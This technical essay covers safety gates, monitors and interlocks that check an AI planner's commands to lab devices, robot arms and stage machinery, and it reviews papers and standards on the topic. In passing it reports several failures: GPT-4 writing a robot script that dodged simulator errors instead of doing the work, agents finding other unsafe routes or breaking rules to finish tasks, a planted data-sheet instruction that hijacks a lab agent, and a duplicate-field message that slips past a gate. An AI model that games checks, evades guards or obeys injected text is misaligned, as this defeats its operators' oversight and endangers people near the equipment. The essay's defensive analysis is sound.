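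They also warned about two programs that read the same message differently. For simple grammars, an engineer can prove that two readers always agree, but for rich enough grammars no general method exists. A planner might send the dispenser this:

```
{"volume_ml": 5, "volume_ml": 500}
```

Some JSON readers keep the first value of a repeated field and others keep the last. If the gate reads 5 and the dispenser reads 500, the gate has checked the wrong value. The gate could refuse messages with repeated fields, or it could write a new message containing only what it parsed and send that to the dispenser instead of the original.

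### Making the model's output well-formed

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software picks one. In constrained generation, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid message, sets the probability of every other token to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities and picks. A finished message is therefore always well-formed, and the gate never has to refuse one for its format.

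Suppose the model has written "volume_ml": 1 and the schema allows whole numbers from 1 to 10. Only a 0, which makes 10, or the closing bracket, which leaves 1, can come next. If the model gave a probability of 0.6 to the digit 5, 0.3 to the 0 and 0.1 to the bracket, the software removes the 5 and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The model was probably about to order 15 ml, and it will now order 10 or 1. If a gate had refused the call for 15 ml instead, the planner would at least have learned about the limit and could have sent two smaller calls.

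Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, measured the benefit of constrained generation in Lang2LTL, which translates orders in everyday language into logical formulas. Constrained generation considerably improved a small model's accuracy on kinds of formula absent from its training data, because the model had been making many syntax errors on them. The constraints could not correct the meaning, and the most common mistake of all three models they trained for the task was a formula with correct syntax that matched none of the known types of order.

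A model can also write commands that pass a check without carrying out the task. Li and colleagues describe an early system in which GPT-4 wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot and received error messages from the manufacturer's simulator. For one long procedure, GPT-4 eventually wrote a script that ran without errors, but the script worked around the errors instead of performing the operations.

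### The dispenser's hourly limit

The following trace starts at nine in the morning. Every call passes the range check, and the sixth breaks the hourly limit.

| Time | Volume ordered | Range check | Total over the past hour, including this call | Hourly check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 10 ml | pass | 10 ml | pass |
| 9:08 | 10 ml | pass | 20 ml | pass |
| 9:15 | 10 ml | pass | 30 ml | pass |
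| 9:24 | 10 ml | pass | 40 ml | pass |
| 9:31 | 10 ml | pass | 50 ml | pass |
| 9:40 | 10 ml | pass | 60 ml | refuse |

A gate that looked at the 9:40 call by itself would find nothing wrong with it, since it is identical to the five before it. This short program keeps the necessary record:

```
recent = []     # time in minutes and volume of each accepted call

def gate(now, volume):
    if volume < 1 or volume > 10:
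        return "refuse: 1 to 10 ml per call"
    while recent and recent[0][0] <= now - 60:
        recent.pop(0)           # forget calls an hour old or more
    if sum(v for t, v in recent) + volume > 50:
        return "refuse: 50 ml per hour"
    recent.append((now, volume))
    return "accept"
```

After refusing the 9:40 call, the gate accepts no more calls until 10:00, when the first 10 ml drop out of the record. The record never holds more than 50 entries, because each accepted call is for at least 1 ml.

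A simpler program might keep one running total and reset it at the start of each clock hour. It would accept five full calls between 9:50 and 9:59 and five more between 10:00 and 10:09, for a total of 100 ml in under 20 minutes. The limit can also fail under the July 2026 revision of MCP, which lets any of several identical servers answer a request. If three servers each keep their own record, the planner can get 150 ml in an hour. The record has to be in one place, survive a restart and cover every route to the pump. Even then, it counts the volume the planner ordered, which may differ from the volume the pump delivered.

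### Schneider's result

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a program of this sort can enforce in principle. He considered monitors that watch a system's steps as they happen and halt the system when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the system will do later or might have done instead. A rule that it can enforce has to meet three conditions:

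1. Each trace passes or fails by itself, without comparison to other traces.
2. Once a trace has failed, nothing that follows can make it pass.
3. Every trace that fails has already failed after some finite number of steps.

If ok(t) means that trace t passes, s is any continuation, and t[..i] is the first i steps of t, the last two conditions are

not ok(t) ⇒ not ok(t followed by s), for every s

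not ok(t) ⇒ not ok(t[..i]), for some i.

Computer scientists call rules that meet all three conditions safety properties. In this technical sense, even a rule against printing on both sides of the paper is a safety property, because a violation happens at a definite moment. In the dispenser's trace, that moment is 9:40. Rules that make access depend on what a program has done before are also safety properties, as Basin (2012) notes. The rule about rinsing is one of these.

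If a rule says the planner must eventually rinse the tube after its last call, the trace never shows a violation, because the planner could still rinse the tube later, however long it has stayed dirty. Halting the planner would only prevent the rinse. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

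If the planner must rinse the tube within ten minutes, a monitor can detect the moment the deadline is missed but cannot prevent the violation, because halting the planner doesn't stop the clock. A monitor can therefore enforce only some safety properties. For example, it can enforce a limit of ten further commands before a rinse by refusing the eleventh. A gate that can send commands as well as refuse them can enforce more, since it could rinse the tube itself.

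Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose the planner has read a patient's confidential test result and then orders 7 ml. If it would have ordered 7 ml whatever the result, the volume reveals nothing about the result. But if it would have ordered 3 ml after a different result, anyone watching the dispenser can infer what the result was. The trace is a single call for 7 ml in both cases.

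When a monitor cannot check a rule, it can enforce a stricter one that it can check. Schneider gives the example of forbidding a program to send any message after it has read a file. This stops the program from leaking what it read, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file. It works only if the monitor recognizes every way of reading a file or sending a message, and some of these may be deep in the system. A gate that refuses every command violates no safety property, so the number of bad commands a gate catches means little without the number of good ones it refuses.

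### Format and range checks on a robot arm

Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, apply the simplest kinds of checks to commands for a real robot arm that pours water, coffee beans and other materials. The planner, Claude Sonnet 4, sends MCP calls that name objects and give a few bounded values, such as how far to tilt a cup. The server checks the fields, then the ranges, and then whether the camera has found each named object, which requires information from outside the trace. If an order is ambiguous, the planner may look at the scene or ask the user, but it has no access to the tools that move the arm. Motion-planning software then works out a path for each valid call and tests it for collisions.

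The full system succeeded in 29 of 40 trials across four tasks, and a hand-written script succeeded in 20. The script did slightly better on the easiest task, with nine successes out of ten to the full system's eight, but on the hardest it succeeded only once in ten trials, while the full system succeeded six times. The full system always picks up, moves, pours and puts back, in that order. A third version, which let the model choose the order of the steps, succeeded in 19 trials.

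The third version kept all the checks on single calls, so its lower score is evidence that controlling the order of calls also helps. A call to pour can have valid fields and still come too early. Retries mattered even more. Without them, the full system succeeded in only 10 of 40 trials, because many planning failures were temporary and a second attempt found another way.

The experiment provides little evidence about the format and range checks themselves. Hong and colleagues never ran the arm without them, and they don't report how many calls the server refused or how many of those refusals were mistaken.

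### A gate for orders in English

SafeGate, presented by Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, checks a harder kind of input, orders in ordinary English, before a robot plans anything. A language model, GPT-4o, first lists the order's hazards, given a description of the scene and of the person the robot is serving. For each hazard, the system looks for a template that states how to prevent it. The system then applies fixed rules. It rejects an order with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If an important fact is missing or no template fits, it asks a person. Otherwise it lets the order through.

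The benchmark has 230 orders, of which 100 are unsafe and 83 are safe. Most of the rest are ambiguous, and the system should respond to those with a question. In this table, an order counts as blocked if the system asks about it.

| System | Unsafe orders let through (of 100) | Safe orders blocked (of 83) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 |
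| SELP, which derives logical rules from the order | 26 | 12 |
| RoboGuard, which applies rules written in advance | 39 | 21 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash got its perfect score by blocking nearly everything, including 73 of the safe orders. SafeGate falsely refused only six, answering four with questions and rejecting two. The middle column alone doesn't show this difference, so the first three systems look equally good there.

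SafeGate did worse on the ambiguous orders, asking for clarification on only 28 percent of them, whereas GPT-4o alone asked on 91 percent. In another test, in a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, but the test contained no safe ones, so a gate that refused everything would have got the same score.

SafeGate's developers also wrote the first templates and supplied the benchmark, which probably favoured their system. On that benchmark, RoboGuard let through 39 of the 100 unsafe orders. In a separate evaluation that Li and colleagues report, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans a robot carried out under attack from over 92 percent to below 3 percent. The two tests used different tasks, and a set of rules can catch only what its writers anticipated.

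SafeGate needs more than the command to judge a sentence such as "bring the bottle to the person in the bedroom". It also needs a language model, a description of the home and some knowledge of the person. The last step is simple enough for someone to read through, but it depends on a list of hazards from a model that could have missed one.

### Checking the plan and the trace

The most thorough of these experiments concerns software tools. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that handles rules about the order of actions and some rules about what must happen later. One rule requires an airline's customer-service agent to confirm, before it cancels a reservation, that no flight on that reservation has been taken. Another requires the amount of a refund to come from a record the agent has looked up.

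Soteria applies such rules twice. The model first writes a plan in a small special-purpose language, and a theorem prover checks every path through it. The language allows branches but no loops, which keeps the plans simple enough to check. If a path breaks a rule, the model gets an explanation and up to eight more attempts. Then, as the agent works, a monitor tests each proposed call against the trace so far and blocks any that would break a rule. When a call is blocked, the agent can consult its plan for another way forward.

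Because the theorem prover has the plan, it can check some rules that Schneider's monitors cannot enforce, such as the file-handling rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. Soteria can confirm that every successful path through the plan includes the read, and it checks again for unfinished duties when the agent says it is done.

The test used four language models on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. It compared Soteria with the same models unguarded and with three other guards, one of which uses a second language model as a judge. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, as shares of all tasks:

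| Tasks | Unguarded: completed | Unguarded: completed with no rule broken | Best of the other guards: completed with no rule broken | Soteria: completed with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria broke no rules with any of the models, while every other method broke some. But He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces, so a monitor that works properly must score zero, even if the rules are wrong. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while going through the results.

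The gain in completed tasks is the more interesting result, since a guard could easily have reduced the number completed. On the airline tasks, plan checking alone still left 10 violations with one model and 24 with another, because agents don't always follow their plans. Adding the monitor brought both numbers to zero without reducing the number of tasks either model completed.

On Toolathlon, Soteria reduced the share of tasks Opus completed from 30.2 to 18.6 percent, and the share the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 16.3 to 9.3 percent. The agent had presumably finished many of the lost tasks by breaking a rule, since both models completed more tasks without a violation with Soteria than without it. The paper doesn't report how many harmless calls the monitor refused. Planning also costs money when a conversation needs a new plan at every turn. An airline task with Opus cost about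 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it.

Blocking calls without offering an alternative can work very badly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of similar customer-service tasks in which a guard stopped 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers point out that the finding comes from a single study. Together with Soteria's results, it suggests that what an agent can do after a refusal matters about as much as the refusal.

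### Orders as formulas

Lang2LTL, the translation system described earlier, takes a different approach and turns the order itself into something a program can check. Its formulas use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. The order "go to the store, but only after visiting the bank" becomes

F store ∧ (¬store U bank).

F means eventually, ∧ means and, ¬ means not, and U means until. The robot must eventually reach the store, and it must stay away from the store until it has been to the bank. A monitor could enforce the second requirement but not the first, for the reason Schneider gives. A route planner can satisfy both because it chooses the whole route in advance.

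Liu and colleagues compared Lang2LTL with Code as Policies, in which a language model writes a program that controls the robot directly. A four-legged robot received 58 orders in two indoor spaces, such as visiting a desk exactly three times or avoiding a table throughout. Lang2LTL handled 52 of them correctly and Code as Policies handled 25. This comparison is fairer than the headline result of 52 against 23, which covers only the orders Lang2LTL got right and so leaves out two that only Code as Policies handled correctly.

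Twelve of the 52 orders were impossible, such as visiting a desk exactly once and also at least twice. Lang2LTL's planner detected the contradiction in all 12 and did not start them, and it carried out the other 40. Code as Policies sometimes stopped on an impossible order, but without identifying the contradiction. It handled unfamiliar wording better than Lang2LTL, and carried out "visit counter at least six times", which Lang2LTL mistranslated.

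All six of Lang2LTL's failures were wrong translations. In a larger test on maps of 21 cities, it translated about 82 percent of orders correctly, but it managed only 49 percent on a set of orders that another group had collected. The planner guarantees only that the robot will follow the formula, so if the translation is wrong, the robot will do the wrong thing.

### Who writes the rules

Someone has to write the rules for all these gates. Critics can fairly say that this moves the difficulty from checking the commands to writing down what the laboratory or airline wants. Language models could write the rules, but their record so far is poor. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. A program could read 96.1 percent of the results, but only 24.8 percent had the correct meaning. The best result Dantas and colleagues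 give for the same kind of translation is 34.2 percent.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may well do much better, but there is little evidence on them. Li and colleagues mention a case study of GPT-5, which found that the formal models it produced were usually correct in syntax but did not settle whether they were accurate in meaning.

A small example shows how such a mistake gets through. In *VerifyLLM*, Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025) have a language model translate household tasks into temporal logic and check the syntax automatically. Their illustration is the task "heat water, add tea, serve", which becomes

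F heat_water ∧ F add_tea ∧ F serve.

The syntax is correct, but the formula asks only that each step happen at some point. A robot could serve the cup first and heat the water afterwards. A formula that fixes the order would be

F serve ∧ (¬serve U add_tea) ∧ (¬add_tea U heat_water).

VerifyLLM then has a language model examine the order of the steps, so the omission does less harm there than in a gate that relied on the formula.

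People can also choose the wrong rule. Li and colleagues describe a collection of faulty programs for factory controllers, some containing malicious code that makes the controller run forever. Those programs would have satisfied the obvious safety rule for a valve, because a rule that only forbids bad actions cannot catch a controller that has stopped doing its job.

For now, the most practical approach seems to be for a model to draft the formulas and for people to check them. He and colleagues did this for Soteria, going through each policy clause by clause to confirm that every rule they could enforce had a formula. It took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. The work is worthwhile because the same rules apply to every later task, but one careful reading wasn't enough, since they had to make further corrections while examining the results.

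Other systems add rules as they go. When SafeGate meets a hazard that no template covers, it asks the user to write a new one. LogicGuard, another system in Li and colleagues' survey, uses a model to turn past mistakes into new rules and drops those that block the planner too often. Dropping these rules reduces false refusals, but a rule might also block the planner often because the planner keeps trying something dangerous.

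Fixed rules can also be combined with a model's judgment. Li and colleagues tested AEGIS, which checks instructions for liquid-handling robots before a run, on 24 procedures. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and falls with both missed errors and false alarms. Rules alone scored 0.741, language models alone between 0.789 and 0.909, and the combination up to 0.968. A model could detect errors that the rules missed, but a laboratory that used only a model would have had no fixed limits to rely on.

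Li and colleagues judge that small, stable requirements, such as a speed limit or the edges of a work area, are easier to specify and enforce than the intent behind a new instruction. The dispenser's hourly limit is one such requirement. A chemist can state it in one sentence, a programmer can write it in ten lines, and both can test it on a trace like the one above before anyone switches on the pump.

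## Why a valid command does not show that it is safe to act

In 1991 the MIDI manufacturers published MIDI Show Control, an extension for theatres and live shows. It has codes for lights, sound equipment, robots, lifts and explosions. A well-formed message could now start a machine capable of killing someone, and the specification includes a warning about this in capital letters.

### From notes to stage machinery

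Lighting companies had adopted MIDI by the late 1980s, but its musical messages included no obvious way to start a lighting cue. According to John Huntington's *A Bit of MIDI Show Control History*, some makers used Program Change messages and others assigned notes to the buttons on their consoles, so few controllers could work together. Andy Meldrum, a programmer at the lighting company Vari\*Lite, proposed a shared set of System Exclusive messages at a trade show in 1989. Charlie Richmond of Richmond Sound Design then organized the group that wrote the MIDI Show Control standard.

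Richmond's first proposal, which survives in the group's correspondence (Richmond Sound Design (1990)), already had codes for dangerous equipment, including rigging, pyrotechnics, hydraulics and gas. He also wanted the messages to belong to MIDI's real-time class, so that receivers would act on them immediately.

Version 1.0 of the specification, reprinted in BrainModular's *MIDI Generator MSC*, lists 55 categories of equipment and 26 commands. This message tells a robot to go:

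F0 7F 01 02 26 01 F7

| Byte | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F0 | a System Exclusive message begins |
| 7F | the format is a shared, real-time one, not a single maker's |
| 01 | the message is for device number 1 |
| 02 | the message belongs to Show Control |
| 26 | the device is a robot |
| 01 | GO |
| F7 | the message ends |

A MIDI cable carries these seven bytes in 2.24 milliseconds. The message would start a lift if the 26 were changed to 23, and set off an explosion if it were changed to 62. The sender can add a cue number after the GO. If there is no cue number, the device runs the next cue in its list, so two identical messages in a row will normally do different things. The robot's own controller stores the movements for each cue, much as a synthesizer stores its sounds.

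A gate could check every byte of this message, but none of them describes the stage.

### Two warnings

The specification gives two reasons for using Show Control with dangerous effects. Digital communication is less prone to cueing errors than "tired or inexperienced stagehands", and its timing is more precise. Both help the right cue start at the right time. But according to the warning in capitals, the standard cannot determine whether it is safe for a dangerous machine to start. A GO message signals only what the sender wants to happen if conditions are safe.

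Trained staff and properly designed safety systems are responsible for establishing whether it is safe to act. The specification calls for emergency stops, deadman switches that an operator must hold down for the machine to run, and automatic devices such as limit switches, proximity sensors and gas detectors.

DMX512 is a widely used standard for controlling stage lights. A DMX512 controller repeatedly sends a packet of up to 512 values, such as the brightness of each lamp. PLASA's *Entertainment Technology USITT DMX512-A* (2013) rules out hazardous applications because the standard does not require error checking. DMX512 also does not guarantee delivery, and receivers may ignore packets they can't process in time. A dimmer that misses one packet can use the next, so the audience probably won't notice. Despite the warning, people also use DMX512 for pyrotechnics and moving scenery.

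The DMX512 warning is about transmission errors, which can turn one valid command into another. For example, Show Control's codes for lifts (23) and flame (63) differ by a single bit. If interference flips that bit in a lift command, the message is still well-formed, and a flame effect with the same device number would respond. A checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message and the receiver recalculates, would catch this error. It would not prevent the danger in Show Control's warning, where the correct message arrives while somebody is standing in the wrong place.

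### The two-worlds argument

Let t be the trace, and let w be the state of the world, including everything relevant to harm that the trace leaves out. Write safe(t, w) if carrying out the latest command in t would do no harm in w. A gate that has only the trace is a function g(t), which returns either "accept" or "refuse". Suppose there are two possible states, w₁ and w₂, such that

safe(t, w₁) and not safe(t, w₂).

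To be right in both w₁ and w₂, the gate would have to accept t in w₁ and refuse it in w₂. It can't, because it doesn't take w as an input, so g(t) is the same in both.

Suppose the next cue lowers a stage lift into its pit. The stage manager's computer sends F0 7F 01 02 23 01 F7, the same command it sent last night. The pit was empty then, but a technician is in it now. If the earlier commands were also the same on both nights, a trace-only gate has to treat the two commands alike.

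A more complex gate would not help, since the argument covers every function of the trace, including a large language model that reads it. Randomness doesn't help either, because a gate that accepts t with probability p wrongly rejects it with probability 1 − p in the safe state and wrongly accepts it with probability p in the harmful one, so the error probabilities always add up to 1.

How often the harmful state occurs matters. If someone is in the pit at one cue in a thousand, a gate that accepts every cue is right 99.9 percent of the time. But with one lift cue per show and eight shows a week, it would lower the lift onto someone about once every two and a half years.

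A theatre can reasonably rely on a competent stage manager not to send the command with someone in the pit. Tonight's trace would then differ from the other night's because it would contain no GO. But this protection comes from the stage manager's judgment, not from the gate. An AI planner that checks the pit first could provide the same protection, to the extent that people can rely on it to check.

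A designer could also add a field such as pit_clear to the command and have the gate refuse any command in which that field is false. The field helps if a working sensor sets it. If the planner sets it from a mistaken belief, the traces on the two nights are identical again.

The argument doesn't apply to commands that are harmless in every state the machine is likely to be in. If a small arm moves so slowly and weakly that it can't hurt anyone, limits on its speed and force may be enough to protect people nearby. A gate can check these limits from the command alone, provided the machine obeys them. The arm may need different limits when it is holding a knife.

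### What feedback adds

Feedback gives the sender or the gate some information about w. MIDI began with almost no feedback, and the best-known result is the stuck note. A keyboard sends 90 3C 40 to start middle C, but someone trips over the cable and disconnects it before the keyboard can send 80 3C 40 to end the note. If the synthesizer is playing an organ sound, the note continues indefinitely.

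Active Sensing is an optional MIDI signal that lets a receiver silence its notes when the connection fails. It does not help when a single Note Off is lost on a working cable, because other bytes keep arriving. The signal also goes only to the receiver, so the keyboard gets no report that the note stuck.

Engineers use similar signals to stop machines when the controller fails, but they first have to decide what a safe stop is. A synthesizer can safely go silent, but a robot that cuts the power to its gripper may drop what it is holding, and a lift that stops between floors may trap its passengers. Restarting requires the same care. In Show Control, the RESTORE command returns a device to exactly the operating status it had before an ALL_OFF command. This works well for lights, but moving scenery could hit someone who has walked under it since the shutdown.

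Show Control 1.0 was deliberately open loop, meaning that devices did not reply to commands. This saved capacity and time, and kept one broken device from holding up messages to the others. Its designers had also discussed a closed-loop version, in which devices would answer. Lighting has since moved in this direction too, with a companion standard to DMX512 that lets lights report their status and faults to the console, according to CITT's *ESTA announces published standards and public reviews*.

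Stage crews have long used a form of feedback for cues. The stage manager warns an operator to stand by, sometimes with a red light, and later gives the "go", sometimes with a green one. Show Control 1.0 has a LOAD command that puts a cue on standby, but the device doesn't confirm that it is ready.

Version 1.1 added commands for a two-phase commit. In the first phase, the controller sends the device a request to prepare, and the device either reports that it is ready or declines. The controller sends the "go" only in the second phase, and the device reports when it has finished. This is especially useful when one machine depends on another. If a lift must not rise until a trapdoor has opened, the controller can wait for the trapdoor's report before starting the lift.

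The device's answer can be wrong if its information is incomplete. A lift might check its motor, brakes and position, then report that it is ready without detecting a technician in the pit. The answer can also go out of date. If the "go" follows two seconds later, someone walking at an ordinary pace could have moved nearly three metres.

### A gate that requires observations

The two-worlds argument no longer applies in the same form if the gate receives observations as well as commands. *ETA* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a robot system, OpenETA. Its gate's decision is gate(c, o, m), where c is the planner's command, o is the current observation and m is the working memory, which includes a list of checks the planner still has to make.

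OpenETA labels each tool by its effect. The planner may make several calls in a row to tools that only read or plan, but only one call at a time to a tool that changes the world. After that call, even if it is unclear whether the command went through, the planner must get a fresh observation before the next action that depends on the state of the scene. If repeated attempts to observe fail, the system stops instead of acting on old images. The system also blocks an action if the planner has not confirmed the target or a safety check has failed.

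In simulation, the full version of OpenETA, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its planner, completed 56 of 400 attempts at 40 tabletop tasks. Successful attempts took about 17 minutes on average. Of the 344 failures, 215 ran out of time and 66 ended in a request for help when nobody was there to answer. The benchmark counts these requests as failures, though asking for help may be the right thing to do around people.

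A lighter version follows the same pattern but has only three tools: one to look, one to mark a point and one to move the gripper. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol as planner, it solved 92 of 130 tasks at the first attempt and 117 within five. With Luna, it solved 21 at the first attempt and 62 within five. The interface was the same, so the results depended heavily on the planner's ability.

These experiments did not test safety. Chen and colleagues did not compare OpenETA with a version that lacked the observation rule, and the simulated scenes contained no people. The team also reports that current general-purpose models don't reliably observe the result of each physical action and correct themselves. This is a good reason to have the interface enforce these steps, whatever the effect on speed.

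### When the feedback is wrong

A gate with sensors decides based on the trace t and the observation o. If two states of the world produce the same t and the same o, and the command is safe in only one of them, the original argument still applies, with g(t, o) in place of g(t). A camera above the stage can distinguish an empty pit from one with a technician in the middle, but not from one with a technician hidden behind a pillar. More sensors reduce the number of states a gate cannot distinguish, but usually do not eliminate them.

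OpenETA had this problem on a real arm, a UR5e from Universal Robots. Its depth cameras, which measure the distance to each visible point, gave much less complete data than the simulated ones. Software that filled in the gaps did not reliably recover object shapes well enough for accurate positioning. In one recording, the arm picks up a bell pepper and carries it towards a basket, but the footage doesn't show whether the pepper ended up inside.

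A model that interprets the images can add errors. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 detectors, all built on vision-language models, that judged whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the shares of successes and failures it recognized. Guessing would score 0.5. If the detector were equally good at recognizing both, and 10 of 100 actions failed, it would miss about two of the failures and raise about 21 false alarms. Such a detector could help a robot decide when to try again, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a pit is empty.

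Sometimes the observation is right and the prediction is wrong. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre a second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres a second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² ÷ 2a = 1² ÷ (2 × 5) = 0.1 metres.

A gate that requires 15 centimetres of clearance would accept the movement. If the arm is carrying a heavy part that halves its braking, it needs 20 centimetres to stop and hits the obstacle. The camera measured the distance correctly, but the gate used the wrong figure for the arm's braking.

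Observations also go out of date while the planner is computing. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person approaches a machine at 1.6 metres a second. If the machine takes half a second to stop after a sensor detects someone, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the sensor's boundary has to be at least that far from the danger, plus a margin. If the signal had to go through a planner that took ten seconds to respond, the distance would be at least 16 metres. Few laboratories have that much room around a robot, so the part of the system that stops the machine has to be much faster than the part that plans.

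### Interlocks and safety-rated functions

An interlock acts at the machine, whatever command arrives. For the stage lift, a designer could run the motor's control circuit through a switch on the door to the pit. Opening the door breaks the circuit, so no GO message can start the motor. A broken wire has the same effect, so this common fault stops the lift instead of disabling the protection.

The switch avoids two weaknesses of a gate. It responds to the state of the door while the lift is moving, whereas a gate decides beforehand, and it does not have to interpret images or language. But it protects only against what its designer anticipated. For example, the technician may already be in the pit when a colleague closes the door, so a careful designer would add a pressure-sensitive edge under the platform, or a reset button that can be reached only from where the pit is visible.

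Interlocks can fail too. Engineers call a protective function safety-rated if they have designed and assessed it to a stated level of reliability. Such functions often use two separate channels that check each other, so that a single fault does not remove the protection. A common grade for industrial robots is performance level d, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. Nobody has comparable figures for a language model's judgment that a workspace is clear.

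ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including the tool on the arm and the space around it. The division makes sense because a robot maker can't know whether a customer will attach a sponge or a blade. The revision makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit, adds guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and addresses cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety.

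Typical safety functions limit a robot's speed, position or force, or stop it when a sensor detects a person. The speed field in a tool call sets the speed the planner requests, while a safety function measures how fast the arm is actually moving and stops it if necessary. In OpenETA's trials, the UR5e arm stopped itself during some sideways grasps because it exceeded an acceleration limit. The stop did not depend on a diagnosis of the cause, which the researchers have not established but suspect is the tuning of the controller or the shape of the path.

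The limits that MHS enforces at a device come before such functions and don't replace them. Each layer has different information, so people can reasonably trust it with different things:

| Layer | What it goes by | What people can trust it for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | instructions, images and memory | proposing a useful action | whatever it misunderstands |
| Gate on the trace | the commands so far | format, range, order and totals | the state of the world |
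| Gate with observations | commands and recent sensor readings | refusing to act when required evidence is missing | sensor errors, and changes since the last reading |
| Safety-rated robot functions | measured speed, position or force | keeping the robot within set limits | dangers those limits don't cover, such as a sharp tool |
| Interlocks around the machine | doors, light beams and pressure edges | stopping the machine when one of them trips | ways into danger that the designer overlooked |
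| Trained staff | a view of the whole scene | judging unusual conditions and pressing the emergency stop | anything too fast or too well hidden |

Several imperfect safety layers can together provide good protection if they fail independently. If a gate misses one person in a hundred and a floor scanner misses one in a thousand, both miss the same person only once in 100,000 cases. But if the gate and the interlock rely on the same camera, one dirty lens can make both fail. The layers also need separate controls. If a planner can switch off the scanner through the same interface it uses to move the robot, the scanner no longer protects anyone from the planner's mistakes.

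## What commands do not say about purpose and authority

A chemist asks her laboratory's AI agent to summarize a supplier's data sheet and then heat sample B4 to 60 °C for 30 minutes, which is the next step in her experiment. The agent opens the data sheet and sends this call:

```
{"name": "heat_sample",
 "arguments": {"sample": "B4", "celsius": 60, "minutes": 30}}
```

Now suppose she wants to keep the sample in position B4 cold and asks only for the summary, but somebody has planted text in the data sheet telling AI agents to heat that sample. The agent opens the sheet, mistakes the planted text for part of its job and sends the same call.

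A gate that has only the trace must treat the two calls alike, because they differ only in what people wanted. Sensors might reveal a technician in a lift pit, but they don't help here because the room is the same both times. The heater works, 60 °C is within its limits and nobody is in danger.

The call doesn't specify what the heating is for, who wanted it, or whether that person was entitled to order it. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the others. A visiting student might want to heat B4 for a good experiment without being entitled to touch the chemist's samples. The chemist is entitled to heat B4 even if she has misread her notes and the heating serves no purpose.

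### Messages that state an intention

In the 1990s, researchers who wanted software agents from different makers to work together tried to standardize what a message was for, as well as its format. They borrowed the idea of speech acts from philosophy, which holds that people use sentences to do things, such as promising or asking. A message in these agent communication languages has a type and a content, and the same content can go with different types. *Agent Communication* (Chopra and Singh, 2012) gives the example of an agent that can inform another that the door is open, request that it be open, or promise that it will be.

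The best-known standard came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which had 56 members from 17 countries in January 2000. The preliminary library that FIPA (2000) published has 22 message types, and FIPA (2002) gave the library the status of a standard two years later. In one of its examples, a scheduling program asks a robot to deliver a box, and the robot agrees but gives the job a low priority. The heating order would look roughly like this:

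```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name planner)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name heater))
  :content
    ((action (agent-identifier :name heater)
      (heat B4 60 30)))
  :language FIPA-SL)
```

This message names its sender, and its type has a formal definition. Let i be the sender, j the receiver and a the action. Leaving aside any preconditions of the action itself, FIPA allows i to send the request only if

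Bᵢ Agent(j, a) ∧ ¬Bᵢ Iⱼ Done(a).

B means "believes" and I means "intends". The planner must believe that the heater is the one to perform the action, and must not believe that the heater already intends to get it done. The message's purpose is Done(a), meaning that the action has happened.

FIPA's definition of "inform" also requires the sender to believe the statement, intend the receiver to believe it too, and not already think that the receiver knows whether it is true. A receiver may then conclude that the sender believes the statement. According to FIPA, whether the receiver should also believe it depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability.

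Both heating orders meet the definition of a request, because in each case the planner believes that the heater can do the job and wants it done. The planner could add an "inform" message stating that the experiment requires heating, and after reading the planted text it might believe this. FIPA's language can express much more than MIDI's, but it describes the sender's state of mind, which the attacker has changed in the planted case.

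### Why nobody could check the intentions

A standard is of little use if nobody can check whether programs follow it. *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language* (Wooldridge, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of test. Checking that a program's messages have the right format is trivial, but checking that the program respects their meaning requires showing, for example, that it believes whatever it informs others of. Nobody could carry out the second test, because nobody knew how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA uses to an arbitrary program.

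The computer scientist Munindar Singh made a similar objection in 1998. He thought the standards were wrong to define messages from the sender's private point of view. Most useful programs have no part labelled "beliefs". Even if two programs stored identical lists of beliefs, the rest of their code could make them act so differently that it would be odd to say they believed the same things. If a designer may simply declare that a program believes what it sends, then every program complies with the standards.

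Wooldridge's reply was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that an engineer can work out from a program. Say that two states of a system look the same to program i if i's own memory and its position in its code are identical in both. Then

i knows φ in state u if φ is true in every state that looks the same to i as u.

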